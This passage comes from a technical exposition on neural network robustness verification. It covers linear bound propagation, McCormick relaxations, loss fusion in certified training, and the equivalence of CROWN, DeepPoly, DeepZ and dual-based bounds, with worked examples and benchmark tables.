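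5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

The same traversal computes the lower and upper bounds, each with its own coefficients and constant. Step 1 ignores successors that do not affect the output because the pass never reaches them. Otherwise, in a network with a second output, for example, a node shared by both outputs might never be processed.

For the lower bound on o, the pass visits the nodes in this order:

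| Node processed | Replacement | Coefficients left | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | o: 1 | 0 |
| o | exact | z1: 1, r: −1 | 0 |
| r | upper line, (2/3)e + 2/3 | z1: 1, e: −2/3 | −2/3 |
| e | exact | z1: 1/3 | 0 |
| z1 | lower line, y1 | y1: 1/3 | 0 |
| y1 | exact | x1: 1/3, x2: 1/3 | 1/3 |

The minimum over the square is −1/3, but a lower slope of 0 for z1 would give the exact answer, 0. In the upper bound, r has the lower line e, so the two contributions to z1 cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

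The method has to process z1 after both of its successors. Without the counts, a breadth-first search could process z1 right after o, when its coefficient was still 1, and again when the contribution from e arrived. The bounds would still hold, but the method would need both of z1's lines, and the result would be [−1, 2] instead of [−1/3, 1].

Luna, the C++ program, also counts each node's unprocessed successors. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* argues that a simple reverse topological order would not be enough. That seems mistaken, since such an order by definition places every node after all its successors, and the counts are one way of producing it.

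### Why the bound is sound

Xu and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, the coefficients of all operations are zero and the inequality still holds. The inequality is then a linear bound on the output in terms of the independent nodes alone.

The proof first shows that the pass visits every operation exactly once, after all of that operation's successors. The nodes are numbered so that each has a higher number than its inputs, and nodes that do not affect the output are left out. The output has the highest number, and the pass visits it first and only once. If the pass visits every node numbered i and above exactly once, then it visits each successor of node i − 1 exactly once, and each of those visits lowers the count of node i − 1 by one. The count therefore reaches zero only once, so node i − 1 enters the queue exactly once.

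Each visit also preserves the inequality, because it replaces one term, Aᵢhᵢ, with a lower bound on that term and leaves the others unchanged. Once the pass has visited a node, the node's coefficient stays zero because no successor remains to add to it.

The theorem assumes that the ranges used to choose the lines are valid. Any of the modes compared earlier can supply these ranges. Li and colleagues point out that if the verifier runs a backward pass for every node, the recursion always terminates because the user supplies the input ranges.

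### What a new operation must supply

To support a new operation H, a programmer mainly has to find a linear relaxation of it. Let v be all of its inputs stacked into one vector. The relaxation consists of two matrices and two vectors such that

A_L v + b_L ≤ H(v) ≤ A_U v + b_U

for every v in the box given by the inputs' ranges. The backward rule then follows automatically. For a lower bound on the output, a node with coefficients A passes A⁺A_L + A⁻A_U to its inputs and adds A⁺b_L + A⁻b_U to the constant.

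An affine operation is its own relaxation, so its bounds are exact. The bounding lines for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are relaxations with one input per neuron. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also supports division, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, maxima, softmax and GELU. In Luna, a new operation needs a relaxation, code to read it from the network file, a rule for interval bounds and, if its slopes will be tuned, code to handle them.

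### The product of two bounded variables

The product of two variables is the most important operation that the 2018 methods lacked. A Transformer's attention mechanism multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, and an LSTM multiplies its stored values by gates that also depend on the input. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two numbers. Sums are already linear, so only the product st of two variables s and t needs a relaxation.

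Let s lie in [l_s, u_s] and t in [l_t, u_t]. The distances of s and t from the ends of their ranges are never negative, so neither is the product of two such distances. For example, expanding (s − l_s)(t − l_t) ≥ 0 gives the first of these four bounds, known as the McCormick envelope:

- st ≥ l_t s + l_s t − l_s l_t
- st ≥ u_t s + u_s t − u_s u_t
- st ≤ l_t s + u_s t − u_s l_t
- st ≤ u_t s + l_s t − l_s u_t

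The error of the first bound is (s − l_s)(t − l_t). It is zero when either variable is at its lower limit and largest when both are at their upper limits, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter.

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same is true of the upper bounds. The weight is a free parameter, like α for a ReLU. Minimizing the volume between the lower bound and the product does not determine the weight, because that volume is the same for both lower bounds and every weighted average of them.

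The choice can still matter a lot. In the running example, y1 = x1 + x2 + 1 lies in [−1, 3] and y2 = x1 + 2 lies in [1, 3]. The true range of their product over the square is [−1, 9], but interval arithmetic gives [−3, 9].

| Bound on y1·y2 | In terms of the inputs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| First lower bound | x2 | −1 |
| Second lower bound | 6x1 + 3x2 | −9 |
| Average of the two | 3x1 + 2x2 | −5 |
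| First upper bound | 4x1 + x2 + 4 | 9 |
| Second upper bound | 2x1 + 3x2 + 4 | 9 |

The first lower bound is exact here, and the second is three times as low as the interval bound. The two ranges alone don't show which lower bound will be better after the substitution.

The way the user writes a function also affects its bounds. If the graph computes x1² as x1 times x1, the relaxation does not use the fact that the two factors are equal. Over [−1, 1], its lower bounds are −2x1 − 1 and 2x1 − 1, and averaging them gives a lower bound of at best −1. A dedicated squaring operation can use the tangent at zero, which gives the exact minimum of 0. The soundness theorem covers both graphs.

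### A second implementation

Luna gives some independent evidence of how well the algorithm works outside the original library. Xu and colleagues keep a single constant d for the whole graph, while Luna sends constants back along the arrows with the coefficients. When a node has two inputs, Luna sends its constant to only one of them, because a constant sent to both would be counted twice when the two paths met again.

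Luna's developers compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 steps of slope tuning in both programs. On CPUs, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five sets, equal on four and slightly wider on two, by 0.22% and 0.05%. The largest improvement was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within 300 seconds, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a GPU, both finished every instance, and Luna was usually two to three times faster.

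The close agreement suggests that neither program has a serious error in the operations they share, but it doesn't prove that either is sound. Luna uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, as its developers say other leading verifiers do, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding errors.

### Perturbing the weights

The algorithm treats weights as independent nodes, like the input, so a user can let the weights vary and keep the image fixed. The first layer's output is then linear in its weights and needs no relaxation. From the second layer on, both the weights and the neuron values they multiply vary, so each product needs the McCormick bounds.

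Xu and colleagues used this to study the idea that a network generalises better if its training loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Let θ₀ stand for the weights. Linear bound propagation gives a number C_U such that

loss(θ₀ + Δ) ≤ loss(θ₀) + C_U for every change Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Training on the right-hand side instead of the ordinary loss makes the network's loss provably low over the whole ball of weights.

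They tested this on three-layer classifiers for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using only 10% or 1% of the training data. They then computed a guaranteed limit on how much the loss could rise if each layer's weights changed by up to 1% of their norm:

| Data | Ordinary training | Training for flatness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.79 to 4.77 | 0.95 to 1.83 |
| FashionMNIST | 6.43 to 9.60 | 1.79 to 2.52 |

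The ranges cover the different amounts of data and batch sizes. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the guarantees on FashionMNIST are weak even after the special training. Some of the reduction may come from tighter bounds rather than a flatter loss, because the training minimizes the bound itself.

Test accuracy tended to be higher with the flat objective, especially with very large batches. Xu and colleagues treat this as some evidence for the hypothesis but say they cannot rule out side effects of the objective. The experiment mainly shows that the same program can bound a different kind of perturbation.

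### Making the loss the output

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss over the whole input set. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss is

log S, where S = Σ exp(−mᵢ)

The sum runs over all K classes, and mᵢ is the margin of the correct class over class i. The correct class has a margin of zero over itself, so it contributes 1 to the sum.

CROWN-IBP puts a lower bound on each margin into this formula, so its final backward pass slows down as K grows. Xu and colleagues instead add the exponentials and the sum to the graph and make S the output node, a technique they call loss fusion. The coefficient matrix then has one row regardless of the number of classes. The ranges of the hidden layers and the margins still come from intervals, so the total time is proportional to that of an ordinary pass.

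Training needs an upper bound on S, because a lower bound would not limit the worst-case loss. The main text and the theorem on loss fusion both describe the bound as a lower bound, but the proof in the appendix uses an upper bound. The exponential function is convex, so its chord serves as the upper line. The lower line is not needed because every exponential enters S with a coefficient of 1.

Fusion can tighten the bound when the margins cannot all reach their minimum at once. Suppose two competing classes have margins 1 + t and 1 − t, with t in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a loss of at most 1.10. Fusion bounds both exponentials with the chord over [0, 2], exp(−m) ≤ 1 − 0.432m. The t terms cancel in the sum, which gives S ≤ 2.135 and a loss of at most 0.76, the exact worst case.

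Xu and colleagues prove that fusion is never looser than the ordinary scheme if both use the same ranges for the margins. In practice the ranges differ, as they acknowledge, because fusion takes them from intervals. In the running example, the margin g − f has a CROWN lower bound of 0.5, so the ordinary scheme limits the loss to log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.47. Interval bounds give a margin range of [0, 3], and the chord over that range limits S to 2 − 0.317 × 0.5 = 1.84 and the loss to 0.61. This is looser than the ordinary scheme's bound but tighter than the 0.69 from intervals alone. The true worst-case loss is 0.31.

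The saving in time is clear when there are many classes. Here are the training times from the earlier cost comparison with fusion added, in seconds per pass over the training data:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Linear bounds, no fusion | Linear bounds, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 130 | 43.7 |
| Seven-layer convolutional, Tiny ImageNet | 22.2 | 4,344 | 98.0 |
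| ResNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 21.5 | 5,581 | 119 |
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet | 50.6 | out of memory | 475 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 98.0 | out of memory | 605 |

DenseNet and WideResNet are two other deep convolutional designs. On Tiny ImageNet, fusion made training about 45 times faster for the two networks that could also run without it. This is somewhat short of the paper's claimed speedup of two orders of magnitude, but fusion also made it possible to train networks that could not be trained this way before.

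### What the training achieved in 2020

The verified error is the percentage of test images that are misclassified or that the verifier fails to certify. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report these verified errors:

| Network | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, linear bounds | Tiny ImageNet, intervals | Tiny ImageNet, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
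| Seven-layer convolutional | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

The verified error of 66.62% was the best published result at the time, but only slightly better than CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. The more elaborate networks did not help on CIFAR-10. The best network also misclassified 53.71% of the unchanged test images, which accounts for most of its verified error.

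On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, the verified error was 91.27%, so fewer than 9% of the images had certificates. Gowal and colleagues had reported 93.87% using interval bounds.

The column headings make the comparison with intervals look more direct than it is. Linear bounds guided the training while ε was increasing, and their weight in the loss fell gradually to zero. On CIFAR-10, the last 1,100 of about 2,000 passes over the data used intervals alone. Xu and colleagues also computed every verified error in the table with intervals. The results therefore show that training with linear bounds can produce networks on which intervals work better, but they don't measure how much linear bounds would certify at test time.

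The gains were much larger on the small text classifiers from the word-replacement tests. Training with up to six replaced words raised verified accuracy at that budget from 38.7% to 77.4% for the Transformer and from 0% to 76.6% for the LSTM. Training on intervals alone did nearly as well, with verified accuracies of 76.6% and 76.2%. Accuracy on unchanged text fell from 82.0% to 78.5% for the Transformer and from 84.9% to 79.4% for the LSTM.

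### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have mostly stopped using linear bounds in the training loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that training on tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on intervals. Citing earlier research, they explain that a tighter relaxation can make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize. The 2020 results are consistent with this because that training used intervals for the hidden layers and ended with intervals alone.

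Pure interval training restricts the network so much that ordinary accuracy suffers. Current methods therefore combine two losses, one from an adversarial attack, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and one from intervals, which is an upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes a family called expressive losses, in which a weight between 0 and 1 moves the loss continuously from the lower bound to the upper bound. Such a loss may lie below the true worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. After training, a verifier that combines relaxations with branch-and-bound provides the proof.

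Both 2026 papers also add a teacher, a network of the same design already trained on adversarial examples. The earlier paper compares the two networks' values just before the last layer, and its preferred loss uses both attacked inputs and interval bounds. Melis and colleagues use the teacher only in the attack part of the loss, which trains the new network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image. The certification part uses only interval bounds. In a common setup, they report certified accuracy up to 5.40 percentage points higher than with the comparison of internal values. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, certifiably trained networks still have clearly worse ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

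## Are CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual bounds the same?

Three research groups reached the backward recursion from different starting points at around the same time. Zhang, Weng and their colleagues bounded each neuron between two lines, Wong and Kolter (2017) started from linear programming in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and DeepPoly came from program analysis. For ReLU networks, the three methods give the same bound if they use the same lower slopes, pre-activation bounds and concretization. In practice they often differ in at least one of these, and they differ more for other activation functions.

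### The dual of the triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. This gives three constraints on the neuron's pre-activation y and post-activation z:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y
- (u − l)z ≤ u(y − l)

With the weights, the biases and the limits on the input, these constraints form a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin. Wong and Kolter wanted to solve one such program for every training image and every competing class, but each program has a variable for every neuron, so a general solver would have taken too long.

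They turned to the dual problem instead, which bounds the minimum without finding it. The dual multiplies each constraint by a number, called a multiplier, and adds up the results. An inequality's multiplier can't be negative, since that would reverse the inequality. Any allowed multipliers that make all the network's variables cancel leave a constant that is a lower bound on the margin. The best multipliers give the exact minimum of the linear program.

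The cancellation can work backwards through the network. Suppose the later layers have left a neuron's post-activation z with a coefficient a.

- If a is positive, the dual puts a multiplier μ on z ≥ 0 and a multiplier τ on z ≥ y. For z to cancel, μ + τ must equal a. The result is az ≥ τy. With α = τ/a, the right-hand side is a times the line αy, and α can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If a is negative, the dual puts a multiplier λ on the third constraint. For z to cancel, (u − l)λ must equal −a. The result is az ≥ −uλy + uλl, and the right-hand side is a times the upper line.

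These two cases are exactly how CROWN's backward pass crosses an activation function. The multipliers on y = Wz + b carry the result through the weights, and the multipliers on the input limits produce the term ε‖a‖₁ of the concretization formula. The two methods therefore correspond item by item:

| Dual problem | Backward pass |
|---|---|
| Multiplier of y = Wz + b | Coefficient of y, with its sign reversed |
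| μ + τ | Size of a positive coefficient of z |
| (u − l)λ | Size of a negative coefficient of z |
| τ/(μ + τ) | Lower slope α |
| Multipliers of the input limits | Positive and negative parts of the input coefficients |
| Value of the dual objective | Concrete lower bound |

The paper's appendix attaches α to μ instead of τ. This seems to be a labeling error, because μ belongs to the constraint z ≥ 0, which doesn't contain y.

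In the running example, g = z1 − z3, where y1 lies in [−1, 3] and y3 in [−3, 1]. The coefficient of z1 is 1, so τ = α. The coefficient of z3 is −1, so 4λ = 1 and λ = 0.25. The dual then gives

g ≥ αy1 − 0.25y3 − 0.75

which is the same expression that the two lines gave earlier.

Wong and Kolter describe the dual as a network that passes the multipliers from output to input. Each unstable neuron scales its multiplier by u/(u − l) or α, depending on the multiplier's sign. One backward pass through this network gives a valid bound, so the method needs no solver.

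A dual solution could also use a neuron's upper and lower constraints at the same time. Both constraints can be tight at once, at the two corners of the triangle where y equals l or u, although Wong and Kolter rule out such solutions at the optimum on the grounds that they can't. These corners matter only if l or u is tighter than the relaxation of the earlier layers implies, for example because it came from an interval pass. The linear program may then give a better bound than any choice of α.

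### Fixing the slope gives Fast-Lin

The dual leaves α free, but Wong and Kolter set it to u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron, which is Fast-Lin's slope. They do this mainly because it makes the whole backward pass linear. They also argue that it is the largest α that adds no penalty to the dual objective, but they seem to overlook that the penalty is cut off at zero, so it is zero for every α from 0 to 1.

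With the slope fixed, the two methods use the same diagonal matrix to propagate bounds through a layer's neurons. More generally, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* states that solving the dual layer by layer gives Wong and Kolter's algorithm when α is free, Fast-Lin when α = u/(u − l), and CROWN when α follows CROWN's rule.

Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's program multiply their matrices in different orders. To bound a hidden layer, Fast-Lin starts at that layer and works back to the input. Wong and Kolter's program works forwards, keeping one row of numbers for each input and one for each unstable neuron in the earlier layers. Because the pass is linear, the order affects the running time but not the result. The forward version needs less computation if few neurons are unstable, though Wong and Kolter still call this step the part of their method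 that scales worst.

### Zonotopes

DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, also goes forwards. It describes the possible values of a layer with a zonotope, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus multiples of shared symbols that range over [−1, 1]. At first there is one symbol for each input. Every unstable ReLU adds a new symbol, η, for its relaxation error. For y1, with a range of [−1, 3], this gives

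ReLU(y1) = 0.75y1 + 0.375 + 0.375η

As η varies from −1 to 1, the right-hand side covers the band between Fast-Lin's two parallel lines.

The earlier comparison of forward and backward mode shows why the symbol η is useful. In that example, p = ReLU(y1) + 1 and q = ReLU(y1) + 2, so q − p is always 1, but forward mode with Fast-Lin's slope gave the bounds [0.25, 1.75]. In a zonotope, p and q contain the same η, so their relaxation errors cancel and the result is exactly 1, as in backward mode.

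DeepZ and Fast-Lin also agree in general. Let e = u|l|/(u − l) be the gap between a neuron's upper and lower bounding lines, and let A be the neuron's accumulated coefficient in the output. The zonotope's upper bound adds Ae/2 for the constant and |A|e/2 for the neuron's error symbol, which sum to Ae if A is positive and 0 if A is negative, as in Fast-Lin. The agreement requires a box-shaped input set, since each input symbol varies independently. Wong and Kolter's forward algorithm stores the same numbers as the zonotope, with one row for each input and one for each earlier relaxation error, although they derived it from the dual.

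Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, confirm that DeepZ and Fast-Lin are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers and 610 hidden neurons, the two methods proved the same share of properties at every perturbation size, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* places Neurify, another verifier from 2018, in the same group because it also uses parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Equal slopes don't guarantee equal bounds, however, because a program that works like forward mode may compute looser bounds than Fast-Lin, as in the q − p example.

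### DeepPoly's back-substitution

DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values, and each step must produce a description that covers every value the real step could produce. The kind of description the analyser uses is called an abstract domain.

Singh and colleagues rewrite the network as a list of assignments, such as x5 ← max(0, x3). They give every variable a numerical lower and upper limit, along with a lower and an upper linear constraint that may refer only to earlier variables. To get the numerical limits of a new variable, DeepPoly repeatedly replaces the variables in its linear constraints with their own constraints until only numbers are left. It chooses the lower or upper constraint by the sign of each coefficient, so this back-substitution is CROWN's backward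 pass. Singh and colleagues give a running time of O(n²L) for one neuron in a network with L layers of up to n neurons, so the whole network takes O(n³L²), the same as full CROWN.

The program-analysis view gives another reason for keeping only one lower line. The triangle has two lower lines, and each substitution could use either. If an expression contains p neurons with positive coefficients, keeping both lines for each neuron gives 2ᵖ linear lower bounds after one step. DeepPoly therefore keeps one line per neuron, with slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines.

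CROWN uses the same rule except in a tie. If u = |l|, DeepPoly chooses 0 and CROWN chooses 1. The network that Singh and colleagues use as their example shows that this can decide the verdict. With inputs in [−1, 1], it computes

- v1 = x1 + x2 and v2 = x1 − x2, both in [−2, 2]
- r = ReLU(v1) + ReLU(v2)

and the margin simplifies to ReLU(r) + 1. Both first-layer neurons are ties. With a slope of 0, r is at least 0 and at most 3, so the next neuron is always on and the margin is at least 1, the exact minimum. With a slope of 1, the lower bound on r is v1 + v2 = 2x1, which can be −2. The next neuron is then unstable, and its lower line has slope 1 because 3 is greater than 2. The margin's lower bound becomes 2x1 + 1, or −1 at worst. So DeepPoly certifies this network and CROWN's published rule does not. Ties should be rare in trained networks, and intervals would also certify this example,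 so it says little about which rule is better.

### When two methods give the same number

All of these methods use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU. For the rest, the lower slopes are:

| Method | Starting point | Lower slope of an unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Dual linear program | Free in [0, 1], but u/(u − l) in use |
| Fast-Lin | Two lines per neuron | u/(u − l) |
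| DeepZ | Zonotopes | u/(u − l) |
| CROWN | Two lines per neuron | 1 if u ≥ \|l\|, otherwise 0 |
| DeepPoly | Abstract interpretation | 1 if u > \|l\|, otherwise 0 |

Two of them give identical bounds on a ReLU network, apart from rounding, if they agree on:

- the lower slope of every unstable neuron, in every pass
- the pre-activation bounds l and u of every hidden neuron
- the linear function of the output that they bound, such as a merged margin
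- the input set, and the formula for the worst case over it

The second condition follows from the first if both methods also bound the hidden layers with their own recursion. It fails if one of them uses interval bounds for those layers, as CROWN-IBP does, or keeps the tighter of two bounds. The fourth condition fails if only one program clips the ball to the valid pixel range.

A verifier that leaves every α free covers all the rows of the table.

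### What the unified theory proves

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* describes these methods in a common framework, which relaxes each nonlinear operation separately by bounding it with a convex function below and a concave function above. Primal methods work directly on the relaxed problem, and the others work on its dual. When each bounding function is a single line, solving either problem greedily, layer by layer, gives the familiar linear bound propagation recursion.

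By the first theorem, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, provided the bounding functions have limited slopes. So a primal method and a dual method that solve the same relaxation exactly give the same bound, and moving to the dual can't tighten it.

A second theorem shows that taking the dual of the original network, without relaxing the neurons first, does not get around this limit. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other operations, the best bound from that dual equals the best bound from the tightest separate relaxation of each operation, which for a ReLU is the triangle. The paper calls this shared limit a convex relaxation barrier, and the next section reports its measured effect.

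The theorem is about the best bounds each method could reach with given l and u. A single backward pass usually gives looser bounds. The theorem doesn't cover semidefinite relaxations or methods that relax several neurons together.

### The Lagrangian dual

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) takes the dual of the original network. The method lets each neuron's value differ from what the previous layer computes, but adds the difference, times a multiplier, to the quantity being minimized. In the true network the differences are zero, so the added terms vanish. Minimizing over the larger set of possible values can only lower the result, so the minimum is a valid lower bound for any choice of multipliers.

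For g in the running example, the method lets y1 and y3 vary independently within their ranges, with prices p1 and p3:

ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3) + p1(x1 + x2 + 1 − y1) + p3(x1 − x2 − 1 − y3)

The minimum splits into separate problems for y1, y3 and the inputs, which are all easy. Some choices of prices give these bounds:

| p1 | p3 | Lower bound on g | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Intervals |
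| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | – |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | Best lower slope |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 | Fast-Lin |
| 1 | −0.25 | −1.5 | CROWN |

The Lagrange multipliers are the coefficients of y1 and y3 in a linear bound. Once a multiplier fixes a neuron's slope, solving that neuron's one-dimensional problem gives the intercept. SLiR does the same thing by sliding a line until it touches the curve. The Lagrangian dual therefore works with any activation function for which the one-dimensional problem is easy, and nobody has to derive bounding lines by hand.

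With more hidden layers, the Lagrangian dual also assigns a multiplier to each post-activation. If the multipliers in neighbouring layers are related in the same way as the backward coefficients, the result is an ordinary linear bound. If they aren't, the mismatch is multiplied by the numerical bounds on the post-activation, as in interval arithmetic. The dual can therefore interpolate between interval and linear bounds, which a backward pass with α between 0 and 1 can't do.

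The Lagrangian dual method improves its multipliers step by step, and a user can stop it at any point and keep a valid bound, so Dvijotham and colleagues call it "anytime". Tuning α has the same property, since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound. The Lagrangian dual is a convex problem, so a suitable step-by-step method approaches the best value from any starting point. When α is tuned, however, slopes from different layers multiply each other, and the search may stop at a local optimum. But the Lagrangian dual has about two multipliers per neuron to adjust, and its bound can be loose until they are well matched.

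Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the optimal dual variables give the same bound as the triangle linear program. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* extends this result to other activations. Since the tightest relaxation of a neuron lies inside the region between any two valid lines, the optimal dual variables give a bound at least as tight as a single backward pass with the same l and u. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) makes this comparison and describes propagation as a rather loose approximation of the original problem.

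Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, split the network differently and prove that their bounds are at least as tight as those of earlier Lagrangian duals. If the relaxation is the same, the barrier allows no improvement at the optimum, so the gain presumably comes before the search reaches it. That is still useful because a verifier rarely has time to get that far. They also report bounds comparable to those of general solvers in a fraction of the time.

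### Curved activations, pooling and rounding

CROWN and DeepPoly are no longer equivalent for curved activation functions. For tanh on the range [−1, 3], CROWN searches for tangent lines to bound the curve. DeepPoly takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, 0.0099, and draws a line with that slope through each end point. This needs no search, but the lines enclose an area of 6.87, compared with 3.02 for CROWN's. Both pairs of lines are sound bounds, and the backward pass uses them in the same way.

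For max-pooling, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower limit as the lower bound and the largest upper limit, a constant, as the upper bound. For a in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3], this gives b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 3. MaxLin's upper bound is never higher than this constant and is usually lower.

DeepPoly handles rounding more carefully than the other methods. Computers store most real numbers inexactly, so a computed bound can be slightly on the wrong side of the true one. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin and Reluplex are unsound in this sense. DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If the interval contains zero, the coefficient's sign is unknown, and that sign determines which of the two lines to use. DeepPoly then replaces the whole term with its numerical limits, which is sound but loses the dependence on the input.

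For tanh and the sigmoid, rounding can make a bounding line cross the curve, which Singh and colleagues say happens frequently for small perturbations. DeepPoly detects this and uses constant lower and upper bounds instead. DeepZ is also sound in floating-point arithmetic. Fast-Lin and the method of Wong and Kolter would need similar changes to be sound in this sense, and Singh and colleagues call adapting Fast-Lin non-trivial.

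GPUPoly and DeepPoly compute the same bound, but they run at very different speeds on most networks. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a short presentation of GPUPoly, however, reports about the same running time for both on networks trained with projected gradient descent, a standard attack.

### Are these only different names?

For a ReLU network with fixed slopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual bounds are three derivations of the same calculation. Having all three was still useful because each made a different extension easy.

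In the dual, α is a free parameter, and any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A program can therefore improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step, as α-CROWN does. Wong and Kolter pointed out this freedom but used the gradient to train the network's weights instead. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, their convolutional classifier had an error rate of 1.80% on unchanged images and provably at most 5.82% under any attack of that size. The best attack they tried raised the error rate to 4.11%. For the same network trained normally, the method could not prove any limit below 100%, and the attack raised the error rate to 81.68%. Their training took about five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as normal training.

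Duality also made it possible to prove when a bound is optimal. The two-line derivation shows that each bound is sound, but not how much tighter it could be with other lines.

Abstract interpretation can also analyse code outside the network. Singh and colleagues used this to verify networks on rotated images, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones. They ran an interval analysis on the rotation program to get limits on every pixel for all angles in a range. Those limits were too loose for a wide range, so they divided it into parts. They then divided each part into smaller pieces, analysed the pieces with intervals, and merged the results into one box per part. Finally, they ran DeepPoly, which takes more computation, on each box. According to the paper, this was the first proof of robustness to such rotations.

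Later work combines the approaches. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses zonotopes to bound the hidden layers and then improves the output bound with a Lagrangian dual. The paper reports tighter bounds than either of the two methods it builds on, and its method can be added to existing dual verifiers.

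## How tight are these bounds beside other incomplete verifiers?

The earlier lower bounds on the running example's output g illustrate most of the differences in tightness. CROWN's slope gives −1.5, Fast-Lin's gives −1.25, interval bounds give −1, and the best slope, 0.25, gives −0.75. The true minimum is 0.

Choosing the slope well therefore removes half of CROWN's error here, but no slope removes the rest. A linear program over the triangle relaxation gives the same bound, −0.75. It reaches that value at the input (0, −1), where y1 and y3 are both 0. The triangle allows the third neuron's post-activation to be 0.75 there, although ReLU(0) is 0.

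### Tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced α-CROWN, the slope-tuning method mentioned in earlier sections. It starts from slopes chosen by a quick rule such as CROWN's and repeats these steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and concretize the result.
2. Differentiate the numerical bound with respect to each slope.
3. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

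The program can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. The paper's formula for the tuned lower bound shows a minimum over α where it should have a maximum, because the aim is the highest valid lower bound.

For g, the derivative with respect to α is the value of y1 at the worst-case input. At α = 1 the worst input is (−1, −1), where y1 = −1, so lowering the slope raises the bound. With steps of 0.3 the search proceeds as follows:

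| α | Worst input | y1 there | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.9 |

The next step returns to 0.4, and the search then alternates between the two values unless the step size shrinks. At the best slope, 0.25, the two corners are equally bad, and so is every point on the edge between them, including the linear program's solution at (0, −1).

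With one hidden layer, the concretized bound is a concave function of the slopes, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes finds the best slopes. In deeper networks, gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find them, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How tuned slopes can beat a linear program

With the pre-activation bounds l and u fixed, the best slopes can at most match the triangle linear program. α-CROWN can still beat a linear program in practice because it also tunes l and u. It computes them with backward passes that have their own slopes, so it can differentiate the output bound with respect to those slopes and optimize them too. A linear program has to hold l and u fixed because, if they were variables, the upper line's slope u/(u − l) would multiply another variable and the problem would no longer be linear.

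The two-hidden-layer example, h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) with p = f + 1 and q = g, shows the effect. If q has lower limit l and upper limit 3, the upper line for ReLU(q) is 3(q − l)/(3 − l). The linear program reaches its minimum at the input (1, 0), where q = 2 and ReLU(p) = 0. A higher l lowers the line at that input.

| Method | Lower limit of q | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's slopes throughout | −1.5 | −2.67 |
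| CROWN's l and u, linear program for the output | −1.5 | −2.33 |
| Tuned slopes throughout | −0.75 | −2.2 |
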